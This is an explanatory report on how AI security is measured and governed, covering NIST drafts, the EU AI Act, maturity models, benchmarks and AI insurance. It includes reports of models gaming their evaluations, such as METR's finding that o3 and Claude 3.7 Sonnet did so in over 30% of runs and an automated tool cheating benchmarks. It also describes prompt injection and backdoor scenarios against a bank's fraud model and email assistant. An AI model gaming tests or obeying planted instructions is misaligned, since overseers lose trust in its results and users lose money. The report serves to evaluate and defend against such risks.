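SA-15(01), one of the additions, comes closest to measuring effectiveness. An organisation sets benchmarks for resilience against known attacks and does not deploy a model that falls short. The bank might decide that testers should get no more than 5% of altered stolen-card payments past the fraud model. If 12 of 400 get through, the model passes with a rate of 3%. But the bank chose the 5% limit itself, and the same model would have failed a limit of 2%, so an auditor learns very little from knowing only that the model met its benchmark.

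For SI-03(08), another addition, NIST recommends checking input for system commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. This is reasonable for a fraud model, which does not follow written instructions, but would do little to protect the email assistant from prompt injection. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI and for agents.

The baseline assumption keeps the overlays short and avoids giving one server two sets of rules. It suits a large bank, but a small firm that adopted only the overlay could leave its ordinary accounts and backups badly protected. Even at the bank, the monitoring control assumes that existing tools already analyse all IT activity, which is a strong claim for any organisation to make. NIST intends to revisit the baseline assumption and has asked for alternatives.

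### Both NIST documents are still drafts

Comments on the profile closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. According to its announcement, NIST planned to publish the next draft in 2026, but in November the project's page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays are also late. NIST had planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in October the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

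According to NIST's summary, one theme of the January workshop was how stable the profile would be over time. Stability matters to anyone who uses the profile for measurement. If the bank reports the share of priority 1 outcomes it has achieved, and the next draft moves several outcomes from priority 3 to priority 1, that share could fall even if the bank's security hasn't changed.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

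Both NIST documents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make some similar safeguards a legal duty, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It also lists threats that providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

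The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. That accuracy figure may not reflect performance under attack. If the email assistant were a high-risk system, its supplier could truthfully declare the 98% it scored on untouched payment requests, even if planted text cut that to 92%. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A buyer should look for this information and for a description of the attacks used in testing.

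The bank's fraud model is probably outside Article 15, because the Act treats credit assessment as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Article 15 would cover a model that assessed loan applicants, and if the bank had built that model, it would have the provider's duties.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley notes that the regulation came into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products.

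### The missing European standard

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of security in numbers, so providers are waiting for a standard that fills in the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have drafted one, prEN 18282, and published a sample of it titled *Artificial intelligence*. For each of the five threats in Article 15, the draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks.

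The draft also has sections on red-teaming, acceptance criteria, testing resistance to poisoning, and what testers assume the attacker knows. These sections come closer to measuring effectiveness than most of NIST's profile does. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that the attacker's knowledge matters. How much the standard helps a buyer will depend on whether its acceptance criteria lead providers to publish comparable figures.

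If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another and justify it in their documentation. The draft leaves the ordinary security of servers and networks to other standards, so it depends on a conventional baseline, as NIST's overlays do.

National standards bodies put the draft out for comment this year. Germany's consultation closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have nearly eleven months to use the standard before their deadline.

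To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary rule that lets a draft skip the final vote if it passes consultation. Consultation comments are then left for the next version. If the rule applies to prEN 18282, the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

Providers are presumed to comply with the law only when they follow a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, so a standard's publication alone doesn't give them legal certainty. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286, which covers quality management and supports Article 17. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Article 15's cybersecurity requirements have no cited standard yet.

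In the meantime, organisations can use EN 304 223 from ETSI, another European standards body. Its 13 principles set baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It is not limited to high-risk systems, so the bank could apply it to the fraud model and the email assistant. It also covers disposal of old models and data, which can easily be left out of an inventory of live systems. But following it does not give a provider the presumption of compliance with Article 15.

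### An attempt to score three older frameworks

Researchers have tried to measure whether frameworks like these make AI secure. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three earlier documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. The researchers accept that none of these is mainly about security, but argue that many organisations rely on them as if they were.

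Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. The audit lists 136 such concerns. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the findings, and the researchers dropped 12 because the experts objected.

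Many concerns were about vague wording. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and to "regular tracking" without giving a frequency. The ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but does not require it. These criticisms are fair, and they also apply to parts of the new profile, which recommends that AI systems be "properly monitored".

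The researchers then rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two. A likely (4) and critical (3) concern therefore has a risk score of 12. They combined the scores into four indices:

| Index | Calculation | NIST | ALTAI | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score, out of 20 | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each cause's share of the total risk, averaged over the causes | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
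| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each cause's share of concerns times its share of risk, added up | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Share of concerns rated high or extremely high | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

The researchers interpret the last row as the share of risks that each framework leaves unaddressed. But the calculation leaves out the risks that a framework handles well. It is simply

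*concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100*

A framework with a single concern, rated high, would have a gap of 100%. One with 200 concerns, half of them rated high, would have a gap of 50% and look better.

The published figures also conflict. The researchers' ratings for each document give a gap of 49 of 78 concerns (63%) for NIST, 17 of 28 (61%) for ALTAI and 19 of 30 (63%) for the ICO, so the three are nearly equal. Elsewhere, the researchers put NIST's gap at 56.41%.

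The average root cause score contains no information about security, because shares of a total always add up to 1 and their average depends only on how many causes there are. The researchers sorted NIST's and the ICO's concerns into four causes, which gives an average of 0.25, and ALTAI's into three, which gives 0.33.

ALTAI's high score for exposure to attack has a similar explanation. The researchers attributed 19 of its 28 concerns to under-defined processes, five to ambiguous wording and four to weak data protection. If every concern is equally risky, the index is

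*(19 ÷ 28)² + (5 ÷ 28)² + (4 ÷ 28)² ≈ 0.51*

This matches the published figure. The index mainly measures how many of the concerns share one cause, and it would fall if the researchers found more concerns with other causes.

The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. Their high agreement scores measured agreement on whether a concern was present, not on how risky it was. If they had rated three of the ICO's 19 serious concerns as medium, its gap would have dropped from 63% to 53%. They also assumed that organisations would follow each document perfectly, and did not estimate how many concerns they had missed. The audit is decent evidence that the three documents are vague, but its indices do not measure how much risk the documents leave.

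### Having a control and knowing that it works

The worry behind the audit is that an organisation can comply with a framework and still be insecure, and this worry does not depend on the indices. The bank could encrypt its training data, log what its assistant does, sign its model files and satisfy an auditor on all three, while the contractor's backdoor approved stolen-card payments. In Schroeder and colleagues' terms, the bank would have good implementation measures and no evidence of effectiveness. The same objection applies to models that grade the maturity of a company's development process.

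Supporters of extending the frameworks can reply that auditors may ask for test results as well as policies. NIST's outline for predictive AI includes penetration testing among its proposed controls, and the European draft has a chapter on testing. Testing is also easier once a control exists and has an owner, because testers have something to attack and someone is responsible for repairing it. This is a good reason to use the frameworks, provided organisations do not report the existence of a control as if it were a test result.

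The bank could report the two separately. Suppose it decides that 40 of the profile's outcomes call for a control on its AI systems that testers could attack:

| Status | Controls | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 36 | 90% |
| In place and tested in the past year | 15 | 38% |
| Passed the test | 9 | 23% |

A board that saw only the first row would think the work was nearly finished. The other rows show that six controls failed and another 21 haven't been tested. The 23% doesn't measure how secure the bank is, because some of the untested controls may work. Staff could also raise the figure by testing the easiest controls first, so the bank should start with the priority 1 outcomes.

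Encryption and backups would not catch false records in stored data, so testers could slip a few hundred marked ones into a copy of the fraud model's training data and see whether anyone noticed before training began.

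## The case against a single AI security measure: the Berryville Institute's argument

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), published in May by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), argues that a high score on a security benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) does not make an AI system secure, and that organisations should instead judge how people build and run the system. BIML is a non-profit that researches the security of machine learning. Its co-founder Gary McGraw thinks nobody can supply a single number for AI security, though a board that receives separate results for dozens of controls may well ask for one. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

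### Security belongs to the whole system

BIML describes security as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a system as a whole and not to any single part. EchoLeak is a good example, because the data got out through several parts of Copilot's system that mostly worked as designed. Testing the language model alone would have missed most of that route.

The same model can also be safe in one deployment and dangerous in another, depending on what it is allowed to read and do. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) made the related point that general AI has so many possible uses, without defined limits, that its risks are hard to assess. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that the worst surprises of the early web came from how people connected servers, browsers and databases,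 and that agents are now at the same stage.

This is a good argument against testing the model by itself, but it doesn't rule out testing the assembled system, as the bank can do with its assistant. Temperature is also an emergent property, since a single molecule doesn't have one, yet thermometers can measure it. Security is different because attackers respond to defences and can try to fool a measurement. This seems a better reason than emergence to doubt that anyone will build a security meter.

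### Benchmarks that leak

BIML also objects that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it. Developers train models on text from the public web, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers.

Suppose an assistant resists 80% of attacks it has never seen. A public benchmark contains 1,000 attacks, and 600 of them were in the model's training data, so the model now resists all of those. Its score is

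*(0.6 × 100%) + (0.4 × 80%) = 92%*

The supplier hasn't necessarily cheated, but a thief who writes a new email faces the 80%.

### Benchmarks that models can cheat

Scores can also be wrong because the test is badly built. BIML cites research from UC Berkeley in which agents received near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task. The Berkeley team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers ten benchmarks for jobs such as repairing software, navigating websites and operating a desktop computer. The team built an automated auditor called BenchJack, which searched each benchmark's code for weaknesses and then wrote a program to exploit them, using only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. These programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving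 any tasks, and BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. In several benchmarks, the agent shared an environment with the program that graded it, and in others it could find the correct answers.

Models sometimes game their tests without being prompted to. The paper cites a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs. It also cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model claimed to score 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history, and without those it would have scored about 61%.

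None of the ten benchmarks measures security, so the Berkeley results support BIML's argument only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a benchmark that attacks an agent also needs an isolated environment and a grader that the agent can't influence. The audit shows that somebody could have produced the published scores by cheating, not that most of them were produced that way.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives the example of τ-bench, which marked an agent that did nothing as correct on 38% of its airline tasks.

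### How reliable is a benchmark?

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to score benchmarks on how far people can rely on them for real decisions. They examined 26 and identified 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 possible remedies. For each problem they calculated

*risk = severity × likelihood*

The likelihood of a problem starts at 1, the worst case, and falls if the benchmark's makers have taken precautions. One problem, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which makes it easier to tune a model to the test. The makers of AILuminate restrict such runs, which McGregor and colleagues judged to cut the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. WinoGrande has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8.

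All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Some of the remedies have drawbacks. For example, keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination but makes it less useful to researchers.

These scores depend heavily on judgement. When five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, or about 60%. The scores also measure precautions, not the bad decisions people have made because of a benchmark. The remedies are still a useful list of things to ask a supplier who quotes a benchmark result.

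### Being good at security work

Many security benchmarks test whether a model can do a security job, such as finding flaws in code. McGraw argued at a meeting of standards bodies near Washington in April that these tests do little to measure how secure the model itself is (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). One such benchmark is AWS's Deception Benchmark, which uses 14,822 samples to test whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. A bank choosing a tool for its programmers would want to know that, but a model could do very well on the test and still obey an instruction hidden in the code it was reviewing.

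Cisco researchers fine-tuned a language model to classify PowerShell scripts, small programs that both administrators and intruders use on Windows machines. The model got better on standard test examples but became easier to fool with scripts rewritten without changing what they did. A buyer who compared the original and fine-tuned models only on the standard test would have chosen the one that was easier to fool.

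McGraw's criticism does not apply to every benchmark, though. Gray Swan's tests attack the model and report an attack success rate, a direct but narrow measure of how well the model resists attack.

### Does this show that no measure can work?

The Berkeley team also tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original tricks, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs, with features such as strong isolation between agent and grader, while the others would need a redesign. With up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

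Zero here means only that BenchJack found no further way in, and others may exist. The team used the same coding agent, Claude Code, for both attack and repair, so both sides may have had the same blind spots. Even so, many of these failures came from poor engineering and could be fixed, and flaws in existing benchmarks don't show that every future one must be broken.

A better argument against a single meter is that somebody would have to decide how much each kind of failure matters. Suppose testers attack two assistants:

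| | Leaks a file | Changes a payment recommendation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1% of attempts | 6% of attempts | 3.5% |
| Assistant B | 4% of attempts | 2% of attempts | 3% |

B has the better average. A law firm with secret files and few invoices should probably choose A, while the bank's payments department should probably choose B. Both can use the separate rates, though no average can be right for both. BIML's argument is therefore convincing against one universal score but much weaker against several narrow measures that each describe the attacker and setting. BIML can hardly object to measurement itself, because the alternative it recommends is also a way of measuring.

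### The precedent from software security

BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on one famous type of bug, the buffer overflow, and on penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a finished system. In 2026, most discussion of AI security is about prompt injection and red-teaming. In the decades after 1998, software security moved on to analysing source code and reviewing how whole systems fit together, and then to comparing how organisations work. BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI.

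Code analysis may be hard to apply to AI, because a model's weights have no faulty line for a reviewer to find. Reviewers can still examine the system's design. A bank, for example, can see from a diagram that its assistant reads mail from strangers and has access to customer files, without understanding the model's weights.

### How BSIMM works

The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, is BIML's main example of comparing organisations. McGraw, who recommends it, created it in 2008 with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess, so he has an obvious reason to favour it. The model describes what organisations do rather than prescribing what they should do. According to InformIT, the first edition covered nine firms and 110 activities. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) puts the current total at 128 activities, in 12 groups called practices.

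An assessment usually takes a few days. As BetaNews' *How BSIMM improves security by letting developers compare security practices* describes, the assessors interview the heads of development, support, operations and testing. They then mark each activity as present or absent. The firm pays for this and gets a scorecard that compares it with the others. Its own results stay secret, while the public report gives the share of firms that carry out each activity:

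*firms seen doing the activity ÷ firms assessed × 100*

There is no perfect score, since an activity that suits a bank may be pointless for a games company.

The sixteenth edition covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers. Its publisher, Black Duck (2026), reports a 10% rise in teams using attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities, and a 12% rise in the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy. Part of these increases may come from a change in participants, because the previous edition covered 121 firms. Much of Black Duck's reporting on AI also concerns AI-written code, which is a different problem from protecting a fraud model.

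Marking an activity as present or absent loses a good deal of detail. If the bank documents the source of its fraud data but not of the examples used to tune its email assistant, neither answer is right. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* used BSIMM's method to study software suppliers, but with five values instead of two, to record how far each organisation had got.

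### What an AI version would record

McGraw asked Venables whether enough organisations are doing this work well to build an AI equivalent, or whether it is too early. Venables thought the industry was probably "on the cusp" of being able to. He also warned against organising AI security around individual attacks, because there will be thousands of them, and named five areas of control that would deal with most. An assessor visiting the bank might look for activities like these:

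| Venables' area | A possible activity at the bank |
|---|---|
| Software lifecycle | Staff verify the signature on every new model version |
| Data governance | Staff can trace each training record to its source |
| Operational risk | A fixed rule limits how many records the assistant can open |
| Identity and access | Each agent has its own account and only the permissions it needs |
| Testing and validation | Testers attack live models regularly, as well as before release |

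Banks would be a sensible place to start. They have used algorithms for years, and Venables says they have teams whose job is to validate models. He finds such structure rare elsewhere. But several teams at a bank share responsibility for AI security, including lawyers and compliance staff, so the interviews would have to cover all of them.

A descriptive model can also record a common mistake as normal practice. A survey of the developers whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke would have found that nearly all tested their work, and a newcomer who copied their weak tests would have made the same mistake. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) describes the organisations it observes as running successful security programmes, but identifying successful AI programmes first requires a way to judge their success.

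### OWASP's AI maturity assessment

OWASP, the foundation behind the AIVSS scoring system, has already published a maturity model for AI, the AI Maturity Assessment. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* dates it to August 2025 and traces it to SAMM, OWASP's older model for software. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the assessment's eight domains as responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels, from ad hoc work to a continuously improved process. According to Tripwire, an organisation can use a light questionnaire or a detailed audit that requires evidence.

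OWASP's levels differ from what BIML has in mind because they set out what good work should look like, whereas BSIMM's activities come from what assessors have seen firms do. The levels also cover more than security. A bank could improve its grade by making its loan decisions fairer, which is worth doing but wouldn't make its systems more secure.

Adding up the levels would hide differences between domains. OWASP's *Step 2*, part of its SAMM guidance, tells assessors to average the answers within each practice and then add the averages. Suppose the bank scored its AI the same way and was at level 2 in all eight domains, for a total of 16. If it rose to level 3 in responsible AI and privacy but fell to level 1 in verification and operations, the total would still be 16, even though the bank would be worse at testing its models and noticing incidents.

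Organisations also tend to rate themselves generously in questionnaires. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a ten-minute self-assessment with five stages, tells them not to rate a capability above stage 2 unless they can point to a document, policy or metric. The rule is sensible, although a written policy is fairly easy to produce. The Cloud Security Alliance has another model, with twelve categories and five levels. Level 3 is the top grade in OWASP's model but the middle one in the Alliance's, so a supplier that advertises "level 3" should say which model it means.

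### Does a mature process prevent breaches?

BIML's alternative assumes that organisations with better processes suffer less harm. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Black Duck's announcement of the latest BSIMM and its description of the model give no breach rates for firms that do more or fewer of the activities. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into rapid software development, found very few studies that had tested security metrics against real data. This lack of evidence doesn't show that better processes make no difference.

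A simple comparison of breach counts could easily mislead, because a mature organisation is also better at noticing breaches. Suppose 20% of mature firms suffer a breach in a year and discover it 90% of the time, while 40% of immature firms suffer one and discover it 40% of the time. The recorded rates are

*mature: 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%*

*immature: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%*

The mature firms look slightly worse, even though they suffer half as many breaches. The problem is greater for AI because hardly anyone has confirmed a backdoor in a model that a business is using, so a researcher would have almost nothing to count. Keeping scores secret makes it even harder for outsiders to match a firm's practices with its later breaches.

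Researchers could avoid some of this by combining interviews with attacks. Suppose 40 banks agree to an assessment and let testers slip ten batches of marked false records into a copy of each bank's training data. If the 20 banks that trace their records catch six batches on average and the other 20 catch two, tracing probably helps. But the difference may instead come from the first 20 having more money and better staff, so the researchers should test the other 20 again after they start tracing.

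## Reporting AI risk to boards and pricing it for insurers

Directors decide how much to spend on security and which risks to accept. Most are not security specialists, so the head of security has to pick a few figures from the many that tests and audits produce. *Beyond the Data Dump* (Philip Harris, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, argues that security teams mostly pick whatever they already collect. Executives ask whether the company is all right and get patching statistics, and a single figure on blocked data transfers can take up an hour of a board meeting without leading to a decision.

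### Two proposals for the board's page

In a column for ISACA, Ali Nouman complains about reassuring dashboards and says boards should ask what share of its AI use the organisation can see, how many of its accounts belong to software rather than people, and which automated decisions nobody can audit. Nouman would also have them ask whether the organisation is adopting AI faster than it can govern it, and how model risk fits in with its other risks.

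IDC divides the measures by audience. Boards get six to ten, covering security risk, compliance, the programme's results and the state of AI governance. Managers get trends in AI incidents and in staff use of unapproved AI tools. Operators get more detailed measures, such as how well controls work from day to day and how often models hallucinate. The US directors' association NACD also wants boards to concentrate on strategic indicators and leave operational ones to management.

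This division would spare directors a lot of unnecessary detail, but it could keep bad news from them. In the bank's planted-event test, for example, staff noticed only four of ten hidden instructions. IDC would class that result as control effectiveness, which it considers too detailed for a board. IDC also tells buyers to get a software platform that produces all three sets of figures, and it advises the companies that sell such platforms. Neither proposal gives a formula or a threshold for any indicator.

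### One indicator in full

The bank could define the auditable share of its fraud model's decisions as

*payments with a complete decision record ÷ payments scored × 100*

A record is complete if an auditor can find what the model received, which version scored it, what the score was, what the blocking threshold was at the time, and what the bank did next.

The total comes from the payment system, which counts payments independently of the model's log. Nobody can check 5 million payments a quarter by hand, so internal auditors draw 400 at random and try to reconstruct each decision. If they succeed for 396, the share in the sample is 99%, and the true share for all payments is probably between 97.5% and 99.7%.

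The head of fraud operations owns the indicator because they can get missing records fixed. The auditors choose the sample so that the owner doesn't assess their own work. The bank sets the threshold at 99%, and if the result is lower, the owner must bring the board a repair plan with deadlines. In samples of only 400 payments, a system whose true share is exactly 99% would miss the threshold by chance in more than a third of quarters, so the board should ask for a larger sample before concluding that records have got worse.

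Staff could game the figure by pooling systems. Suppose the email assistant makes 20,000 payment recommendations a quarter and keeps no usable records of them. Adding them to the fraud model's 5 million decisions lowers the share only from 99% to 98.6%, so the bank should report each system separately. Staff could also stop counting the recommendations as decisions because a clerk gives the final approval, or enter "current" in the version field every time. Auditors can catch this last trick by rerunning some payments through the version named in the record.

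During the contractor's attack this indicator would have stayed at 99% because the 50 wrong approvals had complete records. Those records would still have helped afterwards by showing which version of the model approved the payments.

### Which indicators bear on an attack

| Indicator | Proposed by | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use that is visible | ISACA | Only the amount of AI use |
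| Number of non-human accounts | ISACA | Only the amount of automation |
| Share of automated decisions that can be audited | ISACA | Decisions, after the event |
| List of models and their owners | Both | Model integrity, as a first step |
| Trends in AI incidents | IDC | Decisions, if somebody noticed the incident |
| Accuracy of AI output | IDC | Decisions when nobody is attacking |
| Effectiveness of controls | IDC | Model integrity, trust scores and decisions, if the tests include attacks |

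Only the last indicator could reveal that an attacker can manipulate a trust score, and IDC reserves it for operators. The bank's board should therefore see at least one attack result for each important system, such as the share of altered stolen-card payments that got past the fraud model.

Counts of AI use can mislead even about how much AI is in use. If a bank has five agents sharing one account and gives each its own account with narrow permissions, the number of non-human accounts rises by four, while the number of agents stays the same and the damage any one agent can do falls. The number of non-human accounts that can move money or open customer files would be a more useful measure.

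The bank can't calculate the visible share directly because it doesn't know the total number of AI tools in use, but it could estimate that total with two separate searches. If network logs show 40 tools, a staff survey finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. If the register lists 36 of them, the visible share is 60%. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Both will probably miss tools on personal phones, in which case the real share is lower.

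Nouman also wants metrics to predict the probability of a breach, but the column gives no data linking its indicators to breaches. A director needs an estimate of AI risk in money to compare it with a bad loan.

### Expected annual loss

The basic formula is

*expected annual loss = incidents expected in a year × average loss per incident*

The bank works this out for each kind of incident and adds the results. For hidden instructions that redirect a payment, it can split the first term:

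*attempts per year × attack success rate × average loss per success*

With 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 2% and an average loss of £8,000, the expected annual loss is £32,000. The success rate can be estimated from red-teaming, at least for attackers like the testers, and the average loss can be roughly estimated from payment records. The number of attempts is close to a guess, and the expected loss would be £3,200 with 20 attempts a year or £320,000 with 2,000.

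The bank also needs to know how much its losses could vary. Four £8,000 thefts a year and a 1% annual chance of losing £3.2 million have the same expected cost, but only the second could ruin a small firm. An insurer needs all of this information for every customer. To set a premium, it then adds its expenses and an allowance for bad years.

### Why insurers lack the numbers

Insurers usually estimate the frequency and cost of claims from past claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., first issued May 2026) found no published claims record for any specialist AI policy. Two of the sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had offered such cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but does not publish its losses from this cover. An insurer that had covered 200 customers for a year without a claim could say with 95% confidence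 only that the yearly claim rate was below about 1.5%. If each claim cost $1 million, the expected yearly cost per customer could be anything from almost nothing to about $15,000.

Public incident databases are a poor substitute. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that reported cases in four databases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns against reading these rates as estimates of loss, because they also reflect wider AI use and changes in what people report. The cases may also be the wrong kind. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated the incidents and intellectual property dominated the lawsuits, so these records are little help to an insurer assessing the risk of thieves fooling fraud models. If staff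 record 50 backdoored payments as ordinary card fraud, the attack will not be counted as an AI claim.

Because past losses are scarce, some insurers test the model instead. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they often price AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' think tank, considers simulation promising for the same reason. Simulation can estimate how often a model fails in a given test, but not how many attackers will target it.

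Customers also know more about their AI than insurers do. The firms with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover, and a firm that has bought it may take less care. The Geneva Association suggests making audits and incident reports a condition of the policy. In its report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that cyber insurers can often judge a customer's security from public data, whereas AI systems are mostly internal to the company.

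Even after a loss, the parties may disagree about whether it was an attack. In the case of the forged supplier email, the sender did not break into any system, the assistant had permission to read the message, and an authorised clerk made the payment. Leung and colleagues say it is unsettled whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, the sort of event that cyber policies cover. The bank might claim on its cyber, crime or professional liability policy, and each insurer could argue that another should pay. Physical harm raises the same problem. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes the lawyer Thomas Bentz, who asks whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber cover. Until insurers settle such questions, similar losses will be recorded in different sets of claims data, which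 makes their frequency even harder to estimate.

### A hundred customers and one model

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The expected total is

*100 × 0.01 × $1 million = $1 million*

If the failures are independent, the insurer pays nothing in about 37% of years and more than $5 million in about one year in 1,900. If all 100 firms rely on one model and fail together, the expected annual payout is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $100 million in the other 1%.

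The difference shows up in the price. Say the insurer must have enough money to pay its claims in at least 199 years out of 200, and that holding money beyond the expected $1 million costs it 8% a year. Leaving out its other expenses, the premiums are:

| How the firms fail | Total the insurer must be able to pay | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $4 million | $12,400 |
| In four groups of 25, each with its own model | $25 million | $29,200 |
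| All together | $100 million | $89,200 |

In each case the firm's own expected loss is $10,000. Few firms would pay $89,200 to insure against it, so Leung and colleagues conclude that covering such a failure isn't economically feasible for a private insurer. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot easily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many companies at once. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Aon repeated the warning in November.

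The middle row assumes that the four models fail independently, but they may not. Researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even where firms use different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). Two products may run on the same underlying model or have learned from similar data, and so make similar mistakes. *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a Russian newspaper column by Леви, explains that the researchers' study rests on 50 expert interviews. The study therefore offers informed opinion about how failures could spread and doesn't measure how often they do.

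Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with shared failures. They expect the first steps will be for AI providers to accept some liability in their contracts and for customers to keep a second provider ready. Groups of similar firms might then pool their smaller losses. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens, work for hurricanes because everybody can agree that a hurricane has struck. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent trigger for AI, and a provider's outage might not match the losses that insurers have to pay. The remaining options are a pool run by reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and a government backstop.

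### The exclusions of January 2026

Many US insurers build their policies from standard wording by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for commercial liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them:

| Form | What it removes if the claim arises from generative AI |
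|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The bank's email assistant clearly fits this definition. The fraud model probably doesn't, because it produces only a score, though a lawyer might argue that a score is a response.

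These exclusions matter less for the attacks on the bank, because a stolen payment is neither an injury nor damage to property, so general liability is not the obvious policy to claim under. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber, professional liability, directors' and property policies may still pay for AI losses. W. R. Berkley's separate exclusion is a bigger threat to a bank, because it applies to directors' and professional liability policies and bars claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, which would include the fraud model.

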